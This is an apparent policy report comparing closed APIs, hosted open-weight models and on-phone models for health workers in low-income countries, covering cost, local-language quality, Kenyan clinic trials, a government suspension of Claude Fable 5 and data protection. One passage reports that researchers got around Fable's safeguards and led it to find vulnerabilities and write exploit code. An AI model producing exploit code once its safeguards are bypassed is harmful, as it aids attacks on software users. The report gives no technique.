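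Few people in poor countries own a phone that can run a model offline. According to Baburajan, 22% of people in Eastern Africa use mobile internet, and 45% of those users have a 4G or 5G smartphone. That is about one person in ten, and many of their phones will have too little memory. Memory is also getting more expensive. GSMA reports that it cost more than twice as much in early 2026 as in the third quarter of 2025, and that the price rose another 80–90% in the second quarter of 2026. Memory therefore cost at least 3.6 times as much as it had less than a year earlier. GSMA blames demand from AI data centres, so the growth of hosted AI is making it more expensive to run models on phones.

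Downloading the model also takes a lot of data. Two gigabytes is equal to 333,000 text exchanges of 6 kilobytes each, or 46 years of questions at 20 a day. At $2 a gigabyte, the download costs $4 per phone, and so does each new version. Saving data on text is therefore not a good reason to choose an offline model. The office can avoid most of this cost by downloading the file once and copying it to the phones over Wi-Fi or from a memory card when health workers come in for a meeting.

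### What small models can do, and what quantisation costs

Models of this size can usually tidy up or summarise a short text, translate between major languages and answer questions about a passage in the prompt. They are much less reliable at recalling facts, because they have far fewer weights to store them in. An offline health app should therefore keep the national guidelines on the phone, search them for the relevant page and put it in the prompt, so that the model can explain a dose from the text instead of having to recall it.

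Quantisation makes the model less accurate because it rounds every weight. Suppose the weights in one part of a model lie between −0.8 and 0.8. Eight bits allow 256 evenly spaced values in that range, so rounding changes a weight by at most 0.003. Four bits allow only 16, so the change can be as large as 0.053. Common methods reduce the error by using a separate range for each small block of weights or keeping the most sensitive weights at higher precision.

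In general, 8-bit versions behave almost like the original. Four-bit versions lose a little more quality, and below that it tends to fall quickly. Small models usually lose more quality than large ones. Average scores can hide the loss, because most tests are in English and a model's weaker skills, such as arithmetic or a language it rarely saw in training, may deteriorate first. A good score for the full model in Kinyarwanda therefore does not show that the 4-bit version is safe to use, so the office should test the exact file it plans to install.

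### Batteries and heat

*MNN-AECS* (2025) found that running a model on a phone for twenty conversations used between 6% and 25% of a full charge in less than 15 minutes. It tested a Xiaomi 15 Pro, a Huawei Mate 40 Pro and an iPhone 12. Twenty exchanges is also the daily number assumed for each health worker. That battery use could be manageable for someone who can charge the phone every night, but it might not be for someone who walks to a shop and pays to charge it, particularly if the battery is old.

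The processors in these tests reached up to 80°C. Phones have no fans, so they slow down when they get hot. In *LLM Inference at the Edge* (2026), a Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra lost 15% of its peak speed under continuous use, with only one second between requests. A health worker who asks 20 questions over an eight-hour day would ask one every 24 minutes, so heat should rarely slow the phone down. Hot weather leaves less margin before the back of the phone reaches about 42°C, the limit for holding it comfortably according to *EnerInfer* (2026). Better software can help with both problems. *EnerInfer*'s method produced 38% more tokens per unit of energy used by the phone's AI chip and memory.

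None of the phones named in these battery and heat tests was cheap. The S24 Ultra cost about $1,300 at launch. A phone that sells for under $100 has slower memory and a weaker processor, so it would probably take longer to answer, if the model fitted at all. A health service that wants to rely on offline models should test them itself on the phones it can afford.

A laptop at the health centre can run a larger model than a phone, share it with nearby phones over Wi-Fi and keep going on its battery for a few hours. A server in the district hospital can run an even better model, but health workers in the villages need the mobile network to reach it, so those without a signal can't use it, even if it is only 30 kilometres away.

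### Reaching a hosted model from a basic phone

ITU estimates that 57% of people aged 10 and over in low-income countries own a mobile phone, 25 percentage points more than the share who use the internet. Most people who own a phone but don't use the internet have phones too simple to run a model offline. AI can still reach them through text messages and voice calls, which also work on the old 2G networks that cover some places without mobile broadband.

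To use a model by SMS, a person sends a question to a short number. The mobile operator passes it to a gateway, a computer connected to the internet. The gateway sends the question to a model through an API, splits the answer into text messages and sends them back. The phone needs no data connection, and the model can be closed or open-weight.

Length is the main constraint on answers sent by SMS. One message holds 160 characters in the basic Latin alphabet, or 153 when it is part of a longer text. A 300-token answer in English, about 1,200 characters, takes eight messages. In languages such as Amharic and Hindi, each part holds only 67 characters, so a text of the same length takes 18. If an operator charges one US cent a message, the English answer costs 8 cents to send, more than 200 times the cost of an exchange with GPT-6 Luna in the earlier example. An SMS service should therefore tell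 the model to answer in one or two messages, which leaves little room for warnings and follow-up questions.

A voice line, like the Nigerian hotline for rural health workers, uses speech recognition and a synthetic voice instead of text. It suits people who can't read, and if the number is toll-free, the service pays for the call. But the caller hears every delay, and telephone sound quality makes speech recognition harder.

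WhatsApp needs an internet connection, but it works well over a bad one. It holds messages until the phone reconnects, and people don't expect an instant reply. Users can send a recording instead of typing, so a WhatsApp service can offer speech without having to reply as quickly as a call requires. Many people already have the app, so the health office doesn't have to build and support its own.

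### Power cuts and internet shutdowns

During a village power cut, a model hosted in a distant data centre keeps running, and people can reach it until their phones or the mast's backup batteries run out. A local server needs its own backup power. A machine with one large graphics card, drawing 600 watts, uses 4.8 kilowatt-hours in an eight-hour day, while a laptop drawing 50 watts uses 0.4.

Governments also cut connections deliberately, often around elections, protests or wars. They may order operators to block certain apps, switch off mobile data, or cut the country's links to the rest of the internet. SMS and voice calls often still work when mobile data is off, but an AI service that uses them continues only if its gateway can still connect to the model.

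| Route | No signal | Local power cut | Mobile data blocked | Foreign internet links cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted abroad, by app or WhatsApp | Fails | Works while phone and mast have power | Fails | Fails |
| Hosted abroad, by SMS or voice | Fails | Works while phone and mast have power | Works if the gateway stays online | Fails |
| District server, by app | Fails | Also needs backup power at the server | Fails outside the server's Wi-Fi | Works |
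| District server, by SMS or voice | Fails | Also needs backup power at the server | Works | Works |
| Model on the phone | Works | Works until the battery is flat | Works | Works |

Uganda's government ordered an internet shutdown on the eve of the January 2021 election, and it lasted about five days. A health worker could still have used a model stored on a phone, or one on a server inside the country that could be reached by text message. The blackout in Ethiopia's Tigray region, which began with the war in November 2020, cut off telephone lines as well as the internet, for up to two years in some areas, and much of the region lost electricity. Only a model already on a phone or laptop could have worked there, and only for people with a solar panel or some other way to charge the device.

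## Quality in local languages and in working services

The best open-weight models are about three months behind the best closed ones in general ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, finds when a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China's Moonshot, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and Fable 5.2 now leads with 368. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using a different index, found an average gap of four months in early 2026, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

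The health office could use models of this size only through a host, since Ergo's weights take up about 550 gigabytes even at 4 bits per weight. Models that fit on a single consumer graphics card take longer to catch up with the leading models, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 estimate that the lag is a year or less. Models that fit on a phone are further behind.

Benchmark scores may also overstate how well open-weight models work in practice. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models tend to be more robust than open ones with similar scores, because benchmarks miss some of the qualities that matter in use. General indexes barely test ability in Kinyarwanda or Wolof, for example, and the gap between open and closed models in such languages can be far wider than three months.

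### Closed, open and fine-tuned models in Wolof

Closed models also have a language gap. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) covers tests of several models on seven tasks in 14 African languages. Every model scored higher in English than its average across the African languages, though the size of the drop depends on the language and the task. Google's Gemini 2.0 could sort texts by topic about as well in Kinyarwanda, Swahili, Zulu and Amharic as in English, but sorting texts is much easier than writing medical advice.

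The telecoms company Orange wants to answer customers in Wolof, the most widely used language of Senegal, a lower-middle-income country. Its study, *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models*, compares closed models, ordinary open-weight models and fine-tuned ones on the same tests. Lecorvé, Charlet and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 models and tested them on 63 tasks, 35 of which involve Wolof. The tasks range in size from 16 to 3,641 examples. In the table, 0 is the score of random answers and 1 is the maximum.

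| Model | Type | Understanding Wolof | Writing Wolof | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Closed | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 nano | Closed, cheap | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3 14B | Open-weight | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3 14B, fine-tuned | Open-weight | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, fine-tuned | Open-weight | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

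Qwen3 14B is useless for writing Wolof until it is fine-tuned. It then comes close to the best closed models of 2025, despite having only 14 billion weights. Newer closed models such as Gemini 4 may be further ahead.

The closed models also differ greatly in quality. A buyer who follows the earlier cost comparison and picks the cheapest one may get something like GPT-5 nano, which wrote Wolof worse than a fine-tuned open-weight model with 1.7 billion weights. At 4 bits, the open-weight model would take up less than a gigabyte and fit on many phones. However, its knowledge score was less than half of GPT-5 nano's, and Orange tested it at 16 bits, so a compressed copy might do worse. GPT-6 Luna is newer than GPT-5 nano and may be better, but a low price is still a reason to test a model in Kinyarwanda before relying on it.

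For these scores, Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the free-form answers in Wolof, which could have favoured Google's models. Native speakers checked 450 of its grades and accepted 95%. Orange also asked 12 Wolof-speaking employees to compare answers without knowing which model had written them. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a 67% chance of winning a comparison, the fine-tuned Qwen3 8B 57%, and the original Qwen3 8B 14%. On the quality of the Wolof alone, the fine-tuned model and Gemini were rated about equally.

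Fine-tuning also halved the 14B model's score for calling other software correctly, from 0.70 to 0.35, mostly because the model made unnecessary calls. That could matter in a health app that relies on the model to decide when to look up a guideline. An app that always searches the guidelines first would avoid the problem.

Results from South Asia suggest that fine-tuning a model for a local language doesn't always help. On MILU (Verma et al., 2025), a test of exam-style questions in 11 Indian languages, GPT-4o had the highest average score, 74%. Open-weight models fine-tuned for particular Indian languages did worse than general open-weight models, and only slightly better than random guessing.

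### What fine-tuning adds when there is little text

Developers usually adapt a model to a new language in two stages. They first continue its original training, next-token prediction, on ordinary text in the language. Then they train it on examples of instructions and good answers. The first stage needs a lot of text. In *AfriqueLLM*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had to find enough for 20 African languages. They collected 2.9 billion tokens in Swahili, 481 million in Kinyarwanda and only 92 million in Tswana, and repeated the smaller collections up to five times. They tried several mixtures of training data on Google's Gemma 3. The table gives average scores out of 100 for the version with 12 billion weights.

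| Training data | Translation | Maths | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 52.5 | 24.1 | 48.2 |
| Ordinary text | 65.8 | 23.8 | 46.7 |
| Ordinary text, code, maths and machine translations | 66.2 | 30.9 | 48.5 |

Training on ordinary text made the model much better at translation but slightly worse at maths and knowledge. Yu and colleagues think the model was losing some of its earlier skills because web text in these languages covers a narrow range of subjects. Adding code, maths and translated material raised maths above its original level, but only returned knowledge to almost exactly where it had started.

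So further training can teach a model a language without teaching it much else. Scores on knowledge tests may still rise sharply if the original model could hardly read the language, as happened with Wolof. This is probably because the model can now understand the questions and use what it learned in English. A health office should fine-tune for the language and, as with small offline models, supply the medical information by including guidelines in the prompt.

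For Wolof, Orange could collect only 13 million tokens of ordinary text, too little for the first stage, so it used instructions and answers instead, most of which it translated with Google Translate. Two native speakers rated a sample of 50 translated sentences at 4.6 out of 5 for meaning and 4.8 for the quality of the Wolof. Yu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 for their translations. Both groups needed a closed model or service to make their open-weight models good, and neither could have used this method for a language that the closed services translate badly.

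Some closed developers also sell fine-tuning. The customer uploads sample prompts and answers, the developer trains a private version of the model, and the customer uses it through the API. This works well for teaching a model a format or style, but less well for teaching it a language, because these services generally accept sample prompts and answers rather than hundreds of millions of tokens of ordinary text. They also don't change the tokenizer, so a language that needed too many tokens before fine-tuning still needs just as many afterward.

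A customer that fine-tunes a model through an API never receives the weights of its private version. It can't put the model on a phone or move it to another host, and it may lose the model when the developer retires the base model. Developers generally forbid customers to use the model's answers to build a competitor. They also generally screen the training examples for harmful content, since even well-meant fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. When a customer fine-tunes an open-weight model, nobody else checks the examples.

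### Sunflower, a model for Uganda's languages

Uganda is a low-income country with about 40 languages, most of which the large AI companies have neglected. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation that has partnered with the government since 2023, decided to cover nearly all of them with one model. Akera, Ouma and colleagues (2025) describe the result in *Sunflower*. In their example, the model answered a question in Acholi about how to apply for a passport by explaining where to go, while ChatGPT took it for a question about the distance between two places.

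Much of the text the team needed was not on the web. They scanned out-of-print books, collected dictionaries and proverbs, and transcribed more than 500 hours of talk shows from a local radio station, Simba FM. After removing duplicates, they had about 750 million characters of text. They continued training two Qwen 3 models, with 14 billion and 32 billion weights, on this text and then on about 3,000 examples of instructions and answers. The resulting models tended to repeat themselves endlessly and invent facts. The team reduced both problems by training on pairs of better and worse answers.

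Continued training of the larger model took eight hours on eight Nvidia H200 processors, or 64 processor-hours, which would cost only $256 at an assumed rent of $4 per processor-hour. The main costs of the project were collecting the data, paying translators and running the experiments that led to the final version, and a team in Uganda had an obvious advantage in most of that work. A health ministry that wants a model in its own languages should expect to spend far more on staff and translators than on computing.

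To test the models, professional translators put 100 English sentences about everyday situations, such as a medical consultation or a bank transaction, into 31 languages. The researchers scored each model's translations from 0 to 1 by how closely their character sequences matched the human versions. From the local languages into English, Sunflower 32B averaged 0.435, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.408 and GPT-4o 0.354. From English into the local languages, the averages were 0.357, 0.301 and 0.235, in the same order. Sunflower 32B came first in 24 of the 31 languages. Over both directions it averaged 0.40, compared with 0.19 for Qwen 3 32B without the extra training.

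Sunbird designed the test, which might explain the modest lead over Gemini, but the gain over the original Qwen is too large for that to explain. Knowledge is again the weak point. On multiple-choice questions in Kinyarwanda, where guessing would get about 25%, Sunflower 32B scored 38.6% and GPT-4o 64.2%. Volunteers who tried Sunflower found that it answered questions about things that do not exist, missed slang, and sometimes replied to a question in Dopadhola in the related language Acholi. The Rwandan office could trust Sunflower more to translate a health worker's question than to answer it.

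Sunbird has since worked with Google's Gemma as well. In the Carnegie Endowment article *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, Munga (2026) describes this as a switch made for practical reasons. The smaller Gemma models cost about as much to train as Qwen 3 but use less computing power. They can run on phones, and developers can train them on speech as well as text, which helps people who can't read.

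Sunbird AI has published new models of both kinds, so "switch" is too strong a word. *Sunflower-Gemma4-E2B* is a small model for text and speech, and *Sunflower-Qwen3.5-9B* is a larger one for text. Both are previews, and Sunbird tested them on the same 100 sentences per language. The table gives the average translation score in both directions and, for the Gemma version, the word error rate, which is the number of words wrong, missing or added in a transcript as a share of the words spoken.

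| Language | Gemma version, translation | Qwen version, translation | Gemma version, speech errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 0.62 | 0.67 | 16% |
| Kinyarwanda | 0.50 | 0.59 | 47% |
| Luganda | 0.47 | 0.56 | 50% |
| Acholi | 0.35 | 0.49 | 41% |

The Qwen version translates better in all four languages, and the gap is widest in Acholi, which has the least text of the four. But even Sunbird's 4-bit copy of it is a 7.9-gigabyte download, too big for the phones health workers are likely to have. Offline use therefore means worse translation, especially for speakers of the smaller languages.

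The speech recognition results for Kinyarwanda are not yet good enough for medical use. Nearly half the words contain a mistake, though many of these mistakes are probably small, since Kinyarwanda words are long and only 18% of the characters are wrong. Some mistakes, such as a misspelt verb, may be harmless, but a wrong number in a dose could cause harm. A voice service could read the transcript back and ask the caller to confirm it, though this would make the call longer.

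Sunbird AI also offers *Sunflower-14B-GGUF*, a set of quantised versions of the older 14B model that can run on an ordinary processor, for places with a computer but no graphics card. Sunbird could make these versions because it had the weights, whereas the developer of a closed model would have had to make each one itself.

### Why developers choose Chinese models

Sunbird's use of Qwen is part of a wider pattern. Human Progress quotes a *New York Times* report that thousands of African developers have turned to Chinese models in the past year. They have built legal and business services in Kenya, teaching tools in Nigeria and chatbots in Ghana. Munga argues that they choose these models for price, access and the freedom to change them, and would use American ones that offered the same. Sunbird's work with Gemma, an open-weight model from the American company Google, supports this.

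The figures people cite for this trend need some care. According to Munga, developers have published more than 150,000 derivatives of Qwen models on Hugging Face and 83,000 of Google's. A derivative is any modified version, including a fine-tuned or quantised one. Developers from rich countries publish them too, and one project can account for several, as Sunflower does with its quantised copies.

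The number of derivatives also does not measure how many people a model serves. Hugging Face recorded 426 downloads in a month for Sunbird's Gemma preview and 395 for its Qwen preview. Even download counts are a poor guide to use, because one download can serve a million users and another may never be opened. Derivative counts are good evidence that developers like to build on Qwen, but finding out whether patients, farmers or pupils benefit requires studying a working service.

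### Two studies in Kenyan clinics

The best evidence from working services comes from Penda Health, a private chain of clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. Penda built a tool called AI Consult into its patient records software. As the officer types, the software sends the notes, without the patient's name, to a closed OpenAI model that checks them for possible mistakes. The officer sees any warnings and decides what to do about them.

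*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom et al., 2025) compared 39,849 patient visits with and without the tool. Devex reports that the tool reduced diagnostic errors by 16% and treatment errors by 13%. The researchers came from Penda, OpenAI and Nairobi County, so two of the three organizations had an interest in a good result. Reviewers also had to identify errors from the clinics' notes, and a tool that improves the notes can make care look better than it was or make real improvements easier to see.

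Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then measured patient outcomes in a randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, which used GPT-4o, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

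Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. These raw figures are misleading because some clinics had far more patients in one group than in the other. At the Pipeline clinic, for example, 585 patients saw an officer without the tool and 90 saw one with it. After adjusting for the clinic and the officer, the researchers estimated the tool reduced the odds of failure by 23%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. In absolute terms, the tool might prevent up to 13 failures per 1,000 patients or cause up to one more. The trial therefore did not establish a benefit, and it makes a large one unlikely.

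The tool did improve the records. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds that reviewers approved of the diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the tool, and the result for the treatment plan was similar. The researchers traced no harm to the tool, although a trial of this size could easily miss a rare one. The model cost $0.04 per patient. Spending on antibiotics fell by $0.15 per patient, and that saving may have covered the API bill.

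Better notes did not lead to clearly better health, partly because few patients in these clinics had a bad outcome to begin with and partly because the officers often did not fully follow the warnings. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the most serious warnings and considered 918 safe and appropriate, and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the officer's choice about whether to follow it was unjustified in 716 cases. If the panel is right, a better way of getting busy officers to act on the warnings would have made more difference than a model three months more advanced.

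Individual patients may still have gained a lot. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, a clinical officer named Njeri says the tool helped her catch an infant's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed. This is compatible with the trial's result, because a few large benefits can have little effect on an average over nearly 10,000 patients, most of whom had minor illnesses.

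It is hard to know how far the findings apply to the Rwandan district. Penda's clinics are urban and have good internet connections and regular quality checks. Rwanda's community health workers have much less training than clinical officers, so good advice could help them more, but they are less able to spot bad advice. They would also ask in Kinyarwanda, while Penda's officers have medical training in English.

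### Mothers, farmers and pupils

A well-known service built on a fine-tuned open-weight model also comes from Kenya. Jacaranda Health, a non-profit, runs a text-message line for pregnant women and new mothers, who need only a basic phone to use it. Jacaranda continued the training of Meta's Llama in Swahili, and its help desk uses the resulting model, UlizaLlama, to help answer the women's questions. The service is good evidence that a health organisation can adapt an open-weight model and use it in practice. It is weaker evidence about the model's quality, because human staff can correct the answers.

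Some of the most established AI tools in farming are image-recognition models rather than language models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) mentions farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal. The model can be tiny because it only has to recognise a few diseases. Such tools have had trouble outside the laboratory. When Ramcharan and colleagues (2019) tried one on 720 diseased leaflets in a Tanzanian field, its accuracy score on leaves with pronounced symptoms dropped by 32%.

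The clearest result in teaching comes from a 2024 World Bank trial in Edo State, Nigeria. Secondary school pupils spent six weeks in after-school English sessions, where teachers guided them in using Microsoft Copilot, which used GPT-4. They finished 0.23 standard deviations ahead of other pupils in English. That is a large effect for six weeks, but the other pupils had no extra sessions, so some of it may come from the extra teaching time. Since the subject was English, the trial doesn't show how well the same model would teach in Hausa or Yoruba.

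### Whether the route made the difference

None of these studies compares the access routes directly. Penda and the Nigerian schools used closed models, Jacaranda used an open-weight model, and the cassava farmers used a local one, but the studies also differ in task, country and method. The Rwandan study of health workers' questions comes closest, but it used a different model for each route. Meditron-70B, the locally managed model, failed in Kinyarwanda because of its training data, and it would have failed just as badly through an API.

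The same weights give essentially the same answers wherever they run, unless someone has quantised them. The choice between API access and open weights affects quality by determining which models an office can choose from, whether it can fine-tune them, and how reliably the service works in daily use. The cassava tool lost accuracy because leaves in a field look different from the pictures in its training data, so moving it to a server would not have helped.

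Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease had trouble with both image quality and internet connections in Thailand, an upper-middle-income country. Beede and colleagues (2020) studied 11 clinics where nurses photographed patients' eyes and uploaded the pictures for analysis. The system rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to grade, often because the room was badly lit. That would have happened with a local model too. But the nurses also had to wait for uploads over slow connections. One clinic lost its connection for two hours and screened about 100 patients that day instead of 200. A local model would have avoided those delays.

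A fair comparison would give two groups of clinics the same budget, one to buy the best service it can with a hosted model and the other with an open-weight model run locally. The local group would be allowed to fine-tune its model, and the study would count patients who got no answer as well as those who got a wrong one. Leaving out unanswered questions would make hosted models look better than they are in places with a poor signal, and testing only in English would do the same for open-weight models that nobody has fine-tuned.

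## Who can cut off access and who holds the data

A health office that builds a service on a language model depends on whoever can cut off access to the model, change it, see the data that users send, or decide what the model may say. The table shows who holds each of these powers under the three routes.

| Power | Closed model through an API | Hosted open-weight model | Local model |
|---|---|---|---|
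| Withdraw the service | The developer and its government | The host and its government, but other hosts can offer the same weights | Whoever controls the hardware |
| Change the model | The developer | The host, or the office if it rents space for its own copy | The office |
| See the data | The developer, and courts with power over it | The host, and courts with power over it | The office, and anyone who takes the device |
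| Decide what the model may say | The developer, through training, filters and instructions | The maker through training, the host through filters | The maker through training, until the office retrains the model |

Rented hardware brings in another party. Google, for example, could have switched off the processors that ran Digital Umuganda's copy of Meditron-70B.

### How Claude Fable 5 went offline

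Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. They share the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Anthropic received an export-control order from the US government at 5:21 p.m. US Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, and published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) the same day. The order barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from two of the company's models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

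The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tried the exploit task on eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7, and all of them could do it. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. But if it is right, the order took a model away from users in Kigali because of something a downloadable model could also do.

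The government did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* suggests that the order's most likely legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department had often sent such letters about chip sales to China, but an order covering every foreigner worldwide was unprecedented.

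On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Customers who bought access to Fable through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds had no fixed date for its return.

Fable returned with a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. An older model, Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests instead. Customers had no say in this change. The developer of a closed model can change it as easily as withdraw it.

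The suspension may have been short partly because it also affected Americans, who had reason to want the model back. If AI companies learn to verify nationality, a future order could cut off only foreigners, and it might last longer.

### What stopped and what kept running

*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, kept working. A service that used one of them, or another company's model, would not have been interrupted.

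The most detailed account from Africa is *America Switched Off My AI* (2026), a blog post by a software developer in Cape Town. The developer had used Fable for a few days to fix errors in a company's purchasing data, and trusted it to review other models' work. After the suspension, they fell back on Opus 4.8, which got about 98% of the way through a difficult programming test. Their own platform could in principle switch between AI companies, but only the connection to Anthropic was fully built. The post calls this problem "technical portability, not capability portability", meaning that software can send a request to another model, but that model may not be as good.

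South Africa is an upper-middle-income country, but the suspension also affected poorer ones. Developers and companies in India lost Fable overnight, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*. In Kenya, Techweez's *Claude Users Face Service Disruptions as Anthropic Suspends Fable 5* (2026) covered the disruption. In *Borrow the Ceiling While Building Africa’s Artificial Intelligence Floor* (2026), Wayan Vota, co-founder of ICTworks, a website about technology in development work, says that African ministries, startups and clinics were beginning to build on the service, but gives no examples.

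None of these accounts identifies a clinic, school or farm service that stopped working in a low-income country. This isn't surprising, because the model had been out for three days and services with little money tend to use cheaper ones. The episode proves that a government can switch off a hosted model without warning, but it is little evidence of how much harm that would do. Suspending a cheap model that thousands of health workers had used for a year would probably do much more harm.

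Nineteen days is about 5% of a year. A health worker who loses the signal for 75 minutes a day loses the same amount of time, and many rural users have worse connections. But people can usually wait out a short interruption, whereas during a 19-day gap they go back to the old decision tree.

The obvious precaution is to have a second model ready, and an unused API account costs little or nothing. At the prices used earlier, testing GPT-6 Luna on all 5,609 questions from the Rwandan study would cost about $2. Paying clinicians to check the answers would cost far more, so the office might test only a few hundred questions.

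The second model should preferably not depend on the same government as the first. DW reports that OpenAI was also asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, so an office with accounts at both companies could have lost the newest model from each. There are also few large providers to choose from. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) reports that three providers account for about 88% of API use by US businesses, though its author works for Reflection, an AI company with an interest in open weights. A hosted open-weight model is a good backup because several companies in different countries may offer it.

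*The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) describes foreign politicians' alarm at what some had called a "kill switch". *After Anthropic ban, US battles 'kill switch' backlash* (TechCentral, 2026) reports that in July US diplomats had instructions to counter claims that Washington could turn off AI models overnight. Those claims were correct for Fable, at least. Cooperation continued despite the alarm, and in September Kenya signed a declaration on responsible AI with Anthropic (Whitehead, 2026, *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic*).

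### Unsupported countries and retired models

People in some countries never get access. OpenAI and Anthropic publish lists of the countries they serve, and they can check a customer's billing address, phone number and internet address against the list. In 2025 neither company served North Korea or Syria, both low-income countries. Countries may be left out because of US sanctions or by the company's own decision. Rwanda was on both lists, so the health office did not face this obstacle, but a charity that works in several countries needs to check each one.

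A hosted open-weight model can help a country cut off from a developer's API if a company outside the United States is willing to serve it, because American hosts must obey the same sanctions as American developers. A model run locally works in any country once someone has brought in a copy.

Developers also retire old models, partly to free processors for new ones. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Opus in January 2026, 22 months after releasing it. Its policy has been to give at least 60 days' notice, which is enough time to change a setting in an app but probably not to repeat a clinical evaluation.

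Medical research is slow by comparison. Patients joined the Penda trial in 2025, and its results came out in 2026, the year OpenAI removed the trial's model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. A clinic that trusts a model because of a trial may soon be able to buy only its successor. The successor is probably better on average, but it may have new weaknesses in Kinyarwanda or follow the clinic's instructions differently.

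An office with the weights can keep using the tested version as long as it has a computer to run it. The model's medical knowledge will still go out of date, which is another reason to include current guidelines in the prompt.

### Who can read the questions

An API provider can see what health workers ask, and the contract determines how long the provider keeps the text and how else it uses it. Large AI companies generally promise business customers that they won't train models on their data. The default terms for personal accounts often protect data less, so a health worker who types a patient's symptoms into a free chatbot may expose more than the health office would through an API.

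Safeguards can also require providers to keep more data. Anthropic insists on storing Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get around the model's protections. The company acknowledges that this has hurt it with customers. An office that wants the provider to delete all its data immediately can't use the model.

Removing names, as Penda does, reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. If a village has only one 41-year-old woman with epilepsy, a question that includes her village, age, sex and disease identifies her.

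Rwanda's 2021 data protection law treats health information as sensitive. It requires organisations to store personal data in Rwanda unless the supervisory authority authorises them to store it abroad. The health office should therefore get permission before using a foreign API for identifiable patient data. A model on a phone or a hospital server avoids that step.

Vota points out that most African data already sits on servers in Europe and North America, and that a US statute (the CLOUD Act of 2018) lets American authorities demand data from US companies wherever the servers are. The act covers data that a company possesses or controls, so keeping data in Kigali doesn't protect it if an American company runs the servers. The act applies whether the model on Google's cloud is open-weight or closed.

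American investigators need legal authority to demand the data, and they have little reason to want ordinary clinical questions, such as those about a child's cough. These seem more likely to leak through a hacked account or a stolen phone. The investigators' power to demand data matters more for other government work, such as drafting a negotiating position for trade talks with the United States.

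With a hosted open-weight model, the office can choose which country's law applies. DeepSeek's own service stores users' data in China, but the office could use the same model on a European company's servers.

Local models keep users' questions away from foreign companies, but someone still has to protect that data. A district server with a part-time technician is probably easier to break into than a large provider's data centre. Phones are safest with encrypted storage and old conversations deleted, whether the office uses an API or a local model.

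### The case for holding a copy

Vota argues that African countries should own the basic AI tools their public services depend on, and rent the most advanced models only as an addition. A small model fine-tuned on local data and installed on a health worker's phone needs no API or cloud account, so nobody in Washington can suspend it. This is correct, and it is the strongest argument for local models apart from the fact that they work without a signal. *Openness in AI development* (Giandana Gigena, 2026), written for the digital rights group Access Now, similarly presents openness as a path to long-term independence.

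Companies with a commercial interest in open models make the same argument. Fortune (2026) reported that the Chinese developer Z.ai released a new open-weight model on the Monday after the suspension and promoted it as an alternative to models that can suddenly disappear. Its shares rose over 30% that day. An industry letter on the website of Microsoft (2026), which rents out the processors on which many people would run the alternatives, calls a small number of closed models "single points of failure".

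Alex Gladstein, who has spent two years helping activists use AI through the Human Rights Foundation, focuses on people who fear their own government. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, Gladstein (2026) imagines a dissident who has one night to plan a protest. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, the company can read her plans, a government can request them, and a spy or dishonest employee can steal them. If she runs a model on her own laptop instead, no company has a record.

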